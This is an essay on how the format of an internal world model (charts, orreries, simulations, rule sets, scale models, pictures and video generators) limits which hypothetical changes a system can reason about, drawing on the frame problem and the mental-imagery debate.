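# How the format of an internal world model limits the interventions it supports

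## World models, representational formats and interventions

A world model is an internal representation of an environment that a system uses to predict, plan or answer questions. A chess program that stores the position of the pieces and the rules for moving them has one, as does a person who can tell that a wardrobe will not go up the stairs before trying to move it. Engineers now train neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from very many adjustable numbers, to build world models from video, text or a robot's experience. Two world models can hold the same facts in different forms, as a street map and a list of directions may, and the form affects which changes to the environment the system can reason about.

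In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting. He broke prediction into three steps. A bridge designer, for example, translates girders and loads into numbers, derives further numbers from them, and translates the result back into a bridge. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers, goes through the same steps: its settings stand for oscillations of various frequencies, its mechanism combines them, and its output follows the water level at a port. The machine shares what Craik called a "relation-structure" with the tide, meaning that it works the same way in the respects that matter at the time, even though it looks nothing like the sea.

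Craik expected every working model to break down somewhere, and in one of the book's examples the breakdown depends on the model's form. A calculating machine that represents squaring and cubing by moving pointers along three axes would stop once the cube had grown as large as the machine. A machine that multiplies by repeatedly picking up gear teeth can raise any number to any power if it has enough dials.

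Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes SHRDLU, a late-1960s program that used a handcrafted world model to answer questions about a tabletop of blocks. Such models did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, remarking that "the world is its own best model". Deep learning revived the idea because networks could learn an approximation of their surroundings without a programmer having to write it.

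*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. It also criticises an influential classification by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, which sorts world models into renderers that generate pixels, simulators that predict states and planners that propose actions. One internal model could drive all three kinds of output, so classifying a system by its output does not specify what it represents internally. The effect of a hypothetical change depends on that internal representation.

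### Three models of the solar system

In the lecture *Language Models as World Models* (2024), Jacob Andreas compared three things that people call models. The first is a printed chart that shows the relative sizes of the planets in one part and their distances from the Sun in another. A user can read off how many Earths would fit inside Jupiter's red spot, or how much farther out Saturn is than Mercury, even though nobody wrote those answers down. The chart contains nothing about motion, so a user who asks where the planets will be in three weeks, or what would happen if Jupiter and Mars traded places today, has to calculate the answer by other means.

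An orrery is a clockwork model of the solar system, with planets on arms that move when the user turns a crank. If the arms start in the right positions, the user can run the model forward to find the next eclipse or planetary alignment. But the mechanism fixes the size and shape of each orbit. To find out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, or if Mars had never existed, the user must compute the new orbits by other means, then take the machine apart and rebuild it to display them.

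The last of the three is an N-body simulation, a program that stores the position, velocity and mass of each body and repeatedly calculates how they all pull on one another. A swap means changing a few stored numbers, and the program then calculates the effects. The simulation needs far more computation, and the user has to specify the starting conditions in much more detail and pose questions in a more complicated language. Andreas writes that a Stone Age craftsman could have made the chart and a Renaissance goldsmith the orrery, but the simulation required semiconductors.

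Andreas treats being a model as a matter of degree. Models differ in which questions they let their users answer, and in how much work users must do outside the model to answer the rest. In August 2024, before most of today's models existed, Andreas placed language models between the chart and the orrery.

However, the comparison does not isolate format. The chart and the orrery both leave out the planets' masses, and without them nobody could compute how the whole system would respond to a swap, whatever the format. The difference between the three models therefore comes partly from the information they contain about the solar system and only partly from their format. To isolate the effect of format, a comparison has to hold the information fixed.

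### Content, vehicle and format

Philosophers of cognitive science distinguish a representation's content, vehicle and format. The content is how it represents the world as being. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content. In an example from *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, 2023), coloured paper, a binary file and a pattern of brain activity can all represent Ursula von der Leyen's face. The only properties of a vehicle that matter are those that the system using it responds to. On a paper map, these are the printed shapes and colours, not the type of paper. The format is how the vehicle carries the content.

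"How" is vague, so the two philosophers propose defining a format as a set of constraints on the transformations that vehicles can undergo. Inner constraints fix which values a vehicle can take, and outer constraints fix how a value in one vehicle restricts the values of others. They compare formats to action figures. A cheap figure is rigid, a better one has arms that move separately, and in some figures moving one leg also moves the other. Someone can sort the figures by their moving parts and couplings without knowing which hero each represents.

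An orrery fits this scheme well. Each arm can point in any direction around the centre, but the gears couple the arms, so no planet can move alone. The mechanism also does not allow two orbits to be exchanged.

*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) compares representations that have the same content but different formats. It calls two representations informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever follows quickly and easily from one also follows quickly and easily from the other. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences* (2024) explains that this distinction grew out of the "imagery debate" of the 1970s over whether minds contain image-like representations.

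Larkin and Simon's simplest test is a puzzle with three pulleys, two weights and some ropes in balance. The solver must find the ratio of the second weight to the first, which is five to one. They wrote the puzzle as a list of formal sentences, then indexed the same facts by location, as a diagram does, and applied the same four rules of statics to both. Either way, the solution takes seven inferences. A program that searches the list line by line has to examine 138 elements to make them. It hardly has to search the diagram, because everything about a given rope or weight is in one place and the next useful fact is beside it.

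Two of the seven steps account for 56 of those 138 elements. Both apply a rule with a negative condition, that the weight hangs from the ropes already found *and from no others*. The program must go through the entire list to confirm that nothing else holds the weight up.

The figure of 138 assumes a particular search method, and adding an index to the list would lower it. This fits Larkin and Simon's view that the work required depends on the data, the program that operates on them and how attention is directed. They were also writing explicitly about representations on paper. Still, the pulley problem shows that two representations with the same content can require very different amounts of work, which the planets example could not show.

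The pulley problem stays the same while the solver works on it. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani also discuss a case from animal cognition, taken from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in which the situation being represented changes. Female baboons keep track of a ranking of families and, within each family, a ranking of individuals. If a baboon stored this as a list of sentences, one for each pair of animals, she would have to correct many entries when another female rose in rank. If she used something like a tree diagram, moving that female to a new place would change all of that female's relations at once. Camp hypothesizes that baboons use a tree-like format, which would also explain why they show no sign of the general reasoning that a language-like format should make possible.

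If two representations are informationally equivalent, any conclusion that follows from one eventually follows from the other, and the format affects only how much time and computation the inference takes. But a robot may have to act before a falling cup hits the floor, and a network may have a fixed amount of computation for each step of its output, so such systems cannot complete some inferences. In this practical sense, a format fails to support a change when the system's operations cannot carry the change through within the time and computation available.

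Pictures, maps and sentences are the natural examples of format, but they can mislead us about internal representations. In *Frames of Discovery and the Formats of Cognitive Representation* (2024), Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani argue that public representations have little in common with internal ones beyond the minimum needed to count as representations. People make maps to communicate with other people, who interpret them by convention. Inside a brain or a network, one subsystem responds mechanically to the state of another, without anyone interpreting that state.

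Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular spot. Researchers often describe them as part of a "cognitive map", but neighbouring cells do not stand for neighbouring places. Instead, cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, and this tendency carries the spatial information. It is probabilistic, unlike the layout of a printed map. There is evidence that the same system also handles "distances" between abstract concepts. Somebody who took the word "map" literally would look for a map-like arrangement of cells, which does not exist, and overlook the system's non-spatial uses.

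The analogy with sentences has also misled people. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone able to think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They claimed that this ability requires discrete parts that recombine by rule, as words do, and that neural networks lack such parts and so cannot be the architecture of thought. Later networks approximated the ability without any explicit parts of that kind. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani do accept the public formats as first guesses. Calling a network's internal state map-like is a conjecture that it supports certain transformations, which experiments can then confirm or correct.

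Many philosophers hold that format distinguishes a model from a mere representation, because the relations among a model's parts mirror the relations among the things it represents. The philosopher Patrick Butlin disagrees. His *Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format* (2022) draws on AI research to argue that a representation is a model because of what it is about. This fits usage in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, well. Researchers there call a lookup table, a set of equations or a network a model as long as it gives the state that follows an action.

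Butlin may well be right, and the argument is compatible with defining world models by their subject and use, without requiring mirroring. But the objection concerns which representations count as world models. A lookup table and a set of equations can both count and still differ in what a system can do with them when the environment changes. The objection is more useful as a caution about diagnosis. When a system fails to work out the effects of a change, the cause may be a missing fact, like the masses absent from the chart, rather than the format.

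### Two senses of intervention

Researchers who study world models use the word "intervention" for two different operations. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* asks that a model predict how the environment changes under intervention. This is a simulated intervention, in which the system itself computes the consequences of a real or hypothetical change to the world. Andreas also speaks of intervening in a language model's representations. This is an internal edit, in which someone outside the model changes its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) or its weights (the numbers set by training).

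In an example from Andreas's lecture, researchers can edit a language model to make Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, the chief executive of Apple, but the model's representation of Google does not change to match. Andreas compares this to tearing a piece out of a map, pasting it elsewhere and expecting the rest to stay consistent. Asking the model to suppose that Pichai ran Apple, and to say who might then run Google, is instead a request for a simulated intervention. Success at one kind of intervention is weak evidence about the other, because an edit can change an answer without any of the consequences following, and a system may reason well about a supposition that no engineer knows how to write into its weights.

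To describe simulated interventions, we must also distinguish between seeing, doing and imagining what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a kitchen has a ball on the floor and a bucket that sometimes stands in the doorway to the hall. Someone who has lived there for a while notices that when the bucket is in the doorway, the ball is usually in the kitchen. Seeing the bucket there then gives them good reason to look for the ball in the kitchen.

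Even if the ball usually stays in when the bucket is in the doorway, putting the bucket there might not keep the ball in. The bucket may block the ball, or a parent who mops on Saturdays may first collect the toys in the kitchen and then leave the bucket in the doorway. In the second case, putting the bucket there on a Tuesday would have no effect on the ball. The record of past days can look the same in both cases. A system that has learned only which things occur together can therefore predict whether the ball will stay in when it sees the bucket in the doorway, but may be wrong about what would happen if someone put the bucket there.

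Imagining otherwise means asking how a single past event would have gone if something had been different. Suppose the ball rolled from the kitchen into the hall this morning. Would it have stayed in the kitchen if the bucket had been in the doorway? Answering requires keeping the particulars of this morning, such as the direction and force of the push, changing only the bucket's position, and running events forward again. A claim of this sort is a counterfactual, though Andreas uses the word more broadly, for any hypothetical rearrangement of the planets. Structural causal models, which give each variable its own replaceable equation, formally distinguish the three questions.

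### Four test changes

We can also use the kitchen example to form questions about any format. At the start, the bucket is in the doorway and the ball is still, in the middle of the floor.

| Change | In the kitchen | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Take another action | A child pushes the ball towards the doorway instead of leaving it alone | The ball rolls, strikes the bucket and stops |
| Move or remove an object | Someone takes the bucket away before the push | The same push sends the ball into the hall |
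| Change a rule | The floor has no friction | The ball does not slow down, and the bucket slides off when the ball strikes it |
| State an absence or a generality | There is no ball in this bucket, and every ball in the house is in some bucket | The ball is in another bucket, wherever that may be |

The changes require different things of a world model. A new action changes only the input. The description of the kitchen stays the same, and so does the dynamics model, the part of a world model that computes the next state from the present state and an action. Taking the bucket away changes the description. The system has to remove the bucket while leaving the ball, the floor and the doorway in place, which is easy only if the bucket occupies a separable part of the representation. Removing friction changes the dynamics model itself. A system that learned how balls roll from thousands of videos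 of ordinary floors may have no separate component for friction to switch off.

Unlike the rest, absences and generalities do not correspond to any single scene. "Every ball in the house is in some bucket" can be true of a house with one ball and one bucket or of a house with forty of each. A system that can represent only particular scenes has to choose one, which commits it to a number of balls that the sentence does not specify.

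## Consequences that must be stored and consequences that can be worked out

A program that answers questions about a kitchen can store the answers in advance, or it can store something it can use to work them out when asked. The choice depends partly on format. The usual way of describing this dependence goes back to the psychologist Stephen Palmer, who in 1978 divided representations into intrinsic and extrinsic. Dirlich, Freksa and Furbach (1983) restate his definitions in *A Central Problem in Representing Human Knowledge in Artificial Systems*. A representation is intrinsic when the representing relation has the same built-in constraints as the relation it represents. It is extrinsic when the represented relation has constraints of its own but the structure of the representing relation is arbitrary.

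*Applications of an Implementation Story for Non-sentential Models* (Jonathan Waskan, 2010) gives an example in which Linus is about a quarter taller than Prior, who is about a quarter taller than Mabel. If someone breaks three matchsticks to lengths proportional to these heights, Linus's stick will automatically be longer than Mabel's, because length obeys the same constraints as height. Someone who instead writes "Linus is taller than Prior" and "Prior is taller than Mabel" can't infer that Linus is taller than Mabel without adding a rule that anyone taller than a second person is also taller than everyone shorter than that person. Without the rule, nothing prevents the writer from adding that Mabel is taller than Linus.

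Sentences can describe almost anything, but someone has to spell out all the structure that matters. Dirlich and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle from an intelligence test, a three-by-three pattern with one field missing. Each field contains a black square, whose position in the field matches the field's position in the pattern. To put this into sentences, someone numbers the rows and columns of the pattern and of each field, then states that the square's numbers match its field's numbers in the eight complete fields. The missing field follows easily, but only because whoever wrote the sentences had already seen the solution.

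Waskan keeps Palmer's distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic representations but finds the idea of an "arbitrary" constraint unclear, and redefines both terms by how a system predicts the effects of a change. With an extrinsic representation, the system can predict the effects of a type of change only if a programmer, a learning process or evolution has already stored a separate item for that type. With an intrinsic representation, the system makes the corresponding change to the representation and reads off the result.

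Suppose someone turns the bucket upside down over the ball and slides the bucket through the doorway into the hall. In a scale model of the kitchen, with a toy bucket and a marble, the side of the toy bucket pushes the marble into the hall, even if the builder never thought of this case. The builder could also use the toy bucket to throw the marble at the doorway and see where it lands. A production system, which is a program made of if-then rules, needs a rule for each case. If its only rule about the ball concerns pushing it by hand, it cannot predict the effect of sliding the bucket.

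### The frame problem

Even a rule that correctly gives the effects of a change leaves out everything that stays the same. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this difficulty in 1969 while using formal logic to describe actions. It became known as the frame problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules. Painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. A red object starts in the house, and somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule says that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. The programmer has to add that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its position. Logicians call these additions frame axioms.

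Most actions leave most facts unchanged, and the programmer has to write a frame axiom saying so for nearly every pairing of an action with a fact. One axiom might state, for instance, that opening a door does not change an object's colour, and another that using the telephone does not. A household robot with 50 actions and 200 facts would need almost 10,000 of these axioms. *Actions* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) uses a formula that gives about 20,000, because each pairing needs one axiom for a true fact staying true and another for a false fact staying false.

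Waskan uses the name "frame problem" more broadly, for the question of how a creature or machine with finite means can know the consequences of countless changes, and divides it into two parts. The prediction problem is that people can foresee the effects of far more changes than anyone could have stored one by one. Most people can work out that an airship could stop a flagpole from casting a shadow, though few have ever had occasion to think about it. The qualification problem is that people also know of countless ways in which each prediction could fail. The ball will go into the hall with the bucket unless there is a hole in the floor, or a hole in the side of the bucket, or someone has glued the ball down. As a rule, the prediction would look like this:

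(starting conditions) and (change) and not (exception 1) and not (exception 2) and … → (consequences)

Waskan argues that a system of sentences and rules would need countless rules of this form, each with an endless list of exceptions.

### One statement for each fact

Ray Reiter's *The frame problem in the situation calculus: a simple solution (sometimes)* (1991) had given logicians an answer to part of this, which Waskan does not discuss. The situation calculus is a logical language for describing actions and the situations they lead to.

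Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, explain the method using the fact that an object is broken. The programmer first collects every way in which an action can make this true: someone drops the object and it is fragile, or a bomb explodes next to it. The programmer then collects every way in which an action can make it false, and here the only one is repair. Next comes an assumption that both lists are complete, so that if an intact object has become broken, one of the listed causes must have been responsible. The programmer also assumes that no action makes the same fact both true and false, and that actions with different names are different actions. A single statement, called a successor-state axiom, then covers all the effects and all the non-effects:

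F(do(a, s)) ≡ P(a, s) ∨ [F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s)]

Here F is the fact, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. P stands for the listed ways of making F true, and N for the listed ways of making it false. For example, an object is broken after an action if the action was one of the listed ways of breaking it, or if the object was already broken and the action was not one of the listed ways of repairing it. Talking on the telephone is on neither list, so a telephone call leaves a vase as it was, even though no statement mentions both vases and telephones.

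The robot now needs 200 successor-state axioms, one for each fact, along with 50 statements of when each action is possible and some bookkeeping about names. The axioms are not very long, because the length of each depends on how many actions affect its fact. If four actions affect each fact on average, the axioms cover 800 action-fact pairs, and the programmer never has to write about the other 9,200.

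This works because few actions affect each fact, and that depends on which facts the programmer chose. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a related point by calling a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is on. Switching the refrigerator on or off then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. In a less contrived case, a robot stores each object's position as a distance from the bucket, so moving the bucket changes every entry. If the robot stored distances from the walls instead, moving the bucket would change only the bucket's entries.

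Reiter's method also requires actions to have definite effects, so it cannot handle a coin toss described only as producing heads or tails. It also reduces the work of writing the statements more than the work of using them. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) shows this with a story in which a nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks some and dies of poison. To derive her death, a program needs the fact that she was alive when she drank, but it starts only with the fact that she was alive before the milk went in. It has to apply an axiom to carry that fact past the pouring, and do the same for every other fact it needs and every action in between. Computing all 200 of the robot's facts after a plan of ten actions would take 2,000 such steps, most of them showing that nothing had changed. Thielscher instead gathers the facts about a situation into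 a single expression, so that an action can add or remove the few it affects while the rest carry over together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved", and the figure of 10,000 is no longer a good argument against using sentences. The assumption that the lists of causes are complete is harder to remove. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, and a spoon in the cup moves with it. The robot will work out the spoon's new position only if the programmer remembered that containers carry their contents. The same is true of the ball under the bucket.

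Exceptions cause a related difficulty. Moving an object usually leaves its colour alone, but not if it lands in a pot of paint. In classical logic, adding a statement never cancels a conclusion, so the programmer cannot write the general rule now and add exceptions later. Researchers therefore developed logics in which facts are assumed to persist unless there is evidence to the contrary. This assumption lets a program keep drawing conclusions when nobody has listed every exception, but the program still cannot predict that the ball will be left behind because of a hole that no rule mentions.

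A scale model does better here, though I would not go as far as Waskan.

If the toy bucket has a large enough hole in its side, the marble slips out without anyone having to write an exception, but the builder must have known about the hole and cut it. One description of the kitchen replaces a separate list of exceptions for every prediction. This leaves much less to specify, but somebody still has to decide which features of the real kitchen to include. Fodor and other philosophers regard this question of relevance as the deeper frame problem. Waskan concedes that models have problems of their own but considers them far easier to solve.

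### Are computed models really sentences?

A computer does not contain a physical scale model, so Waskan has to explain how it could contain anything like one. Craik's criterion of a shared "relation-structure" is too loose, because any set of sentences that gives the right answers also shares a relation-structure with its subject. Requiring a physical likeness would be too strict, since there would have to be literal buckets and balls in the head. The remaining option is to call a representation model-like if it works the way a scale model does.

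The philosopher Ned Block and Zenon Pylyshyn, the main critic of image-like representations in the dispute over human imagery, objected to this. A programmer can make a grid of numbers behave like a sheet of paper, so that when a figure moves, its distances from everything else change accordingly. But the grid has only the spatial constraints that the programmer wrote into it, whereas paper already has its own. Block concluded that, once we see how the computer does this, "the representation of the line is descriptional". Pylyshyn's argument would make every computed picture or model extrinsic. All AI world models would then be in the same position as the production system, able to handle only changes whose consequences were already stored.

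Waskan's answer relies on finite element models, which engineers use to test designs. To find out how a sheet of material responds to a blow, an engineer represents it as a mesh of small polygons. The program stores the coordinates of the polygons' corners and rules for how those coordinates may change under loads and collisions. Waskan agrees that everything at this level is explicit and extrinsic, if it represents objects at all, and compares the mesh elements to Lego bricks. But an engineer can use them to build models of a bucket, a ball and a doorway. If the engineer then puts the bucket over the ball and slides it, or uses it to throw the ball, the program can compute what happens without anyone having had to anticipate either change.

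The argument depends on the point that properties found at one level of description are often missing at another. For example, the same machine is a set of switches at one level, a set of memory registers at the next, and a system applying rules to symbols at the level above that. Waskan argues that a system can likewise be a set of rules about coordinates at a low level and an intrinsic model of a bucket at a higher one.

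This answer refutes the claim that computation always requires stored consequences. The rules concern corners, surfaces and forces. None refers to a bucket, so none could contain the result of sliding a bucket over a ball. Block could still call the whole program a description, but that label would no longer imply that the program can handle only the changes someone listed. The argument doesn't show that human brains contain models of this kind, only that a brain capable of computation could. Waskan leaves the further claim about human brains to later research.

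Waskan also writes that an engineer could use the model of the ball and bucket to find out what would happen if the air pressure fell dramatically, but this works only if the program includes air. If its rules cover only solid bodies, there is no air pressure to lower, and someone has to write new rules before the engineer can use the model to answer the question. A finite element model is therefore intrinsic for changes that its rules cover and extrinsic for the rest.

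The feature Pylyshyn complained about is an advantage when someone wants to change a rule. In a scale model, friction comes with the materials, so the builder can reduce it by polishing the floor but cannot remove it. In a finite element model, the programmer had to write friction in, and so can set it to zero and have the program compute how the ball and bucket move without it.

### A difference of degree

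Sentences can also have consequences that nobody listed. Thielscher's story needs one rule that mixing something poisoned into a substance makes that substance poisonous, and another that a living person who drinks something poisoned dies. No rule covers pouring poisoned milk into tea and then drinking the tea, but the aunt's death follows from the two rules together, given that the milk was poisoned and she was alive when she drank. Waskan's formula, which has a separate entry for each change and its consequences, fits a collection of very specific rules but not sentences in general.

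The difference between intrinsic and extrinsic therefore looks like one of degree, and depends on the type of change. Systems differ in how many changes they can follow through for each result or rule that someone had to build in. A table that pairs each change with a stored result supports only the changes it lists. Rules about poison and drinking support many combinations of pouring and drinking, but none that involve spilling the cup. Rules about the motion of small pieces of matter support a vast range of changes to solid objects.

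Being intrinsic in this sense also differs from being picture-like or concrete. In the murder story, nobody knows at the start whether the milk is poisoned. A set of sentences can leave that open, and a detective can infer that the milk was poisoned from the aunt's death and the fact that the tea was harmless beforehand. A concrete model has to contain either poisoned milk or harmless milk, so its user would have to run both versions and compare them with what happened. Waskan accepts that scale models and finite element models, on their own, cannot represent triangles in general, or the fact that Joe's house is blue without also representing the rest of the house. It is therefore hard to represent absences and generalities with such models, even though they work well for new arrangements of objects.

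Working out consequences also takes time. A finite element program may have to update thousands of coordinates repeatedly to find that the ball ends up in the hall, while a stored rule gives the answer in one step. A robot with little time to act may be better off with stored rules for changes that come up often.

A system's answers do not readily show whether it stored the consequences or worked them out. Palmer, in *The Nature of Perceptual Representation*, argued that the same is true of people. When someone performs a task that requires a piece of information, it is hard to tell whether they retrieved it or inferred it on the spot. Likewise, a program that correctly predicts where the ball goes may have a stored rule for that case. Correct predictions for many unfamiliar combinations of changes are better evidence that it works the consequences out, because it could not have stored them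 all.

Waskan counts the "activation and weight vectors" of neural networks among the extrinsic representations that cannot solve the frame problem. But his own argument about levels gives a reason to doubt this classification. Training might have built an intrinsic model out of a network's numbers, just as an engineer builds a model of a bucket out of mesh coordinates. Looking at the numbers alone cannot show whether it has, just as looking at a list of coordinates cannot show what happens when the bucket slides.

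## Pictures and video

In a picture, each part represents a part of the scene, and distances between parts of the picture represent distances between the corresponding parts of the scene. A photograph of the kitchen from directly above works this way, and so does a grid of numbers in a computer, as long as the program treats neighbouring cells as neighbouring places. Moving the ball in the picture therefore also changes its distance from everything else, which makes pictures intrinsic representations of spatial layout.

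### Operations on a picture

Suppose the photograph is a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each with its own colour. To shift the ball to the right, a program copies the colours of the ball's cells into cells further along the same rows. To rotate the picture by an angle θ around its centre, it moves the colour at position (x, y) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ). To check for obstacles between the ball and the doorway, it scans the cells along the way one at a time. Zooming spreads a small region over the whole grid, which makes a small object easier to examine but adds no detail. Overlaying places one shape over another and checks which cells they share. For instance, the program can shift a table's outline over the doorway to find out whether the table would fit through.

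Nothing in the grid marks which cells belong to the ball, so some other process has to identify them before the program can move it. The program then has to fill the cells that the ball used to cover. The photograph does not record the floor underneath, so whatever fills those cells is a guess, such as a copy of the nearby tiles.

The operations also contain no mechanics. If the program shifts the ball far enough, the ball's cells will overlap with the bucket's, but the grid doesn't specify which of the two would give way. A picture can show where everything is after a given movement, but something else has to determine that movement.

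### Free rides and forced specificity

A picture often shows facts beyond those used to draw it, just as the matchsticks showed that Linus is taller than Mabel without anyone having compared the two. The logician Atsushi Shimojima called a conclusion reached this way a "free ride" in *On the Efficacy of Representation* (1996). For ten objects in a row, nine statements about neighbours are enough to make a drawing that shows all 45 left-right relations between pairs, including 36 that nobody stated.

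The person who draws ten objects puts in nine relations and can read off 36 more. If mental images provide free rides in the same way, people can learn from them by inference, without making new observations. This would count against the view of Jean-Paul Sartre and Ludwig Wittgenstein who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, held that nobody can learn anything about the world from a mental image because it contains only what the person put there.

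The drawback of free rides is that a picture has to be specific. Suppose someone knows only that the table and the ball are both to the left of the bucket. Any drawing will also put the table to the left of the ball, to its right, or level with it, and the person has no basis for choosing. Covering every possible order of five objects in a row takes 120 drawings.

Negation is awkward for a related reason. A drawing of an empty bucket looks the same whether the artist knows there is no ball in it or didn't think about balls. The artist can draw a ball and put a red line through it, as on a no-smoking sign, but the line doesn't represent anything in the kitchen, so the viewer has to know the convention to interpret it. "The ball is in the bucket or behind the table" needs two drawings and some way of indicating that only one of them is right. Blurring the ball can leave its exact position open,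 but only within one region, and the bucket may be far from the table.

Keith Stenning and Jon Oberlander, in *A Cognitive Theory of Graphical and Linguistic Reasoning* (1995), argued that this restriction also makes diagrams easy to use, because a diagram leaves only a few definite cases to consider, whereas a set of sentences can leave open a huge number. The argument is plausible for problems that have few cases, but it doesn't help with a house that may contain any number of balls.

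### Do people use inner pictures?

The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes three meanings of "mental imagery": the experience of seeing something in the mind's eye, a picture-like representation in the mind or brain that is supposed to cause this experience, and any inner representation that causes it, picture-like or not. Hardly anyone now denies the experience, so the imagery debate is about the representations that cause it. The experiments in this debate are useful here because they were designed to identify a format from behaviour alone.

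Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler ran the best-known mental rotation experiment, reported in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971). They showed eight people 1,600 pairs of line drawings of objects made of ten cubes joined face to face. Half of the pairs showed the same object from different angles, and the rest showed mirror-image objects that no rotation could make match. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different". When the objects were the same, response time rose linearly with the angle between them, from about one second at 0 degrees to more than four seconds at 180 degrees. This corresponds to turning an inner object at roughly 60 degrees per second.

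The result suggests that people gradually transform a representation of the object, since a list of sentences about how the cubes connect would not need to pass through the angles in between. However, it is poor evidence that the representation is a flat picture, because participants were just as fast when the object had turned in depth, bringing new faces into view, as when the drawing had only turned on the page. The formula above can turn a grid on the page but cannot turn an object in depth, because the grid doesn't contain the hidden faces. The representation that participants rotated therefore included information about three-dimensional shape.

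In *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information* (1978), Stephen Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser tested whether mental images preserve distance. Participants memorised a map of a fictional island with seven landmarks until they could draw it accurately. They then pictured the map, concentrated on one landmark and heard the name of another place. If that place was on the map, they imagined a black speck flying straight to it and pressed a button when it arrived. Across the 21 distances between landmarks, the average time rose almost linearly with distance, with a correlation of 0.97. Kosslyn concluded that distance in the image represents distance on the map, as the picture format requires.

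In *The Imagery Debate* (1981), Zenon Pylyshyn gave another explanation for the delay. People know that a moving speck takes longer to cover a longer distance. When an experimenter asks them to imagine one, they use this tacit knowledge to decide how long to wait. The delay would then reflect their beliefs about moving objects and would not be evidence about the format of the image. To support this, Pylyshyn changed the task. Participants imagined a light going off in one place and another coming on elsewhere at the same moment, and they took no longer when the two places were far apart than when they were close together.

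Tacit knowledge less easily explains the results of an experiment by Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker, *Spontaneous Imagery Scanning in Mental Extrapolation* (1982). Participants saw a few dots, which then disappeared. An arrow appeared on the blank screen, and they had to say whether it pointed to where one of the dots had been. Nobody asked them to form an image or scan across it, but they still took longer when the dot had been further from the arrow. Pylyshyn later replied that participants could see the screen and attach the remembered dots to places on it, so they may have been scanning the real space in front of them. That is a fair reply to this experiment, but it differs from his explanation of the island experiment.

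A picture should also be open to reinterpretation. The duck-rabbit is a drawing that people can see as a duck facing one way or a rabbit facing the other. In *Can Mental Images Be Ambiguous?* (1985), Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg let 15 people who had never seen the drawing practise on other ambiguous figures, then showed it to them briefly. When the participants pictured it from memory and tried to find the second animal, none of them could. When they drew it from memory and looked at their own drawings, all 15 found it. Chambers and Reisberg concluded that a mental image, unlike a drawing on paper, comes with an interpretation, such as which side is the front of the head.

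Finke, Pinker and Martha Farah replied with *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery* (1989). They asked people to close their eyes and build a figure in steps. For example, participants imagined a capital D, turned it 90 degrees to the left, and put a capital J underneath. Many recognised the result as an umbrella, and seldom guessed it before the final step. So people can sometimes discover an unexpected shape in a mental image, which is the same kind of free ride that drawings give.

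The two results are compatible. The D and the J keep their shapes, and the participant only has to recognise what they make together. Seeing the duck as a rabbit requires reversing front and back and treating the bill as ears. Mary Peterson and colleagues later found that some people can reinterpret the duck-rabbit in imagination if they get suitable hints. These results suggest that images preserve some spatial layout together with a description of what the parts are, and that people find the description hard to change.

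Eric Bigelow, John McCoy and Tomer Ullman tested specificity directly in *Non-commitment in Mental Imagery* (2023), which reports five studies with more than 1,800 people. Participants imagined a simple scene, such as a person knocking a ball off a table, and then answered questions about it. They could answer that they had not imagined the property in question. Most people gave this answer for at least some basic properties, like the colour of the ball, that anyone would notice at once in a photograph. This was also true of people who said they had imagined the scene vividly. Participants distinguished not having imagined a property from having forgotten it or being unsure. When the researchers removed the option, participants readily named a colour.

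This is a serious problem for the idea that people have something like an inner photograph. It is less of a problem for other picture theories, since a pencil sketch doesn't give the ball a colour either, and Kosslyn's theory allows people to fill in an image part by part. But some properties are optional in a sketch, so a person who had only an inner sketch would need another way to store the colour when it mattered. The studies also rely on what people report about their own experience, and people invent colours when pressed, which shows how unreliable such reports can be. I take the results as evidence that human imagination combines a coarse spatial layout with properties that people add when they need them.

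### Video-generating world models

A person who imagines a ball can leave its colour open, but a video generator has to give every pixel in every frame a colour. *Twin Rollouts* (2026) describes one step of an interactive video model as follows:

x(k+1) = G(x(≤k), a(k), ε(k))

Here x(≤k) is all the video so far, a(k) is the user's latest action, and ε(k) is a set of random numbers. The trained network G uses these to produce the next frame or short sequence of frames. In a diffusion model, a common type of video generator, the network starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a clear picture remains. Different random numbers give different continuations. If a ball might roll left or right, each run shows only one outcome, so the user has to run the model several times to see both.

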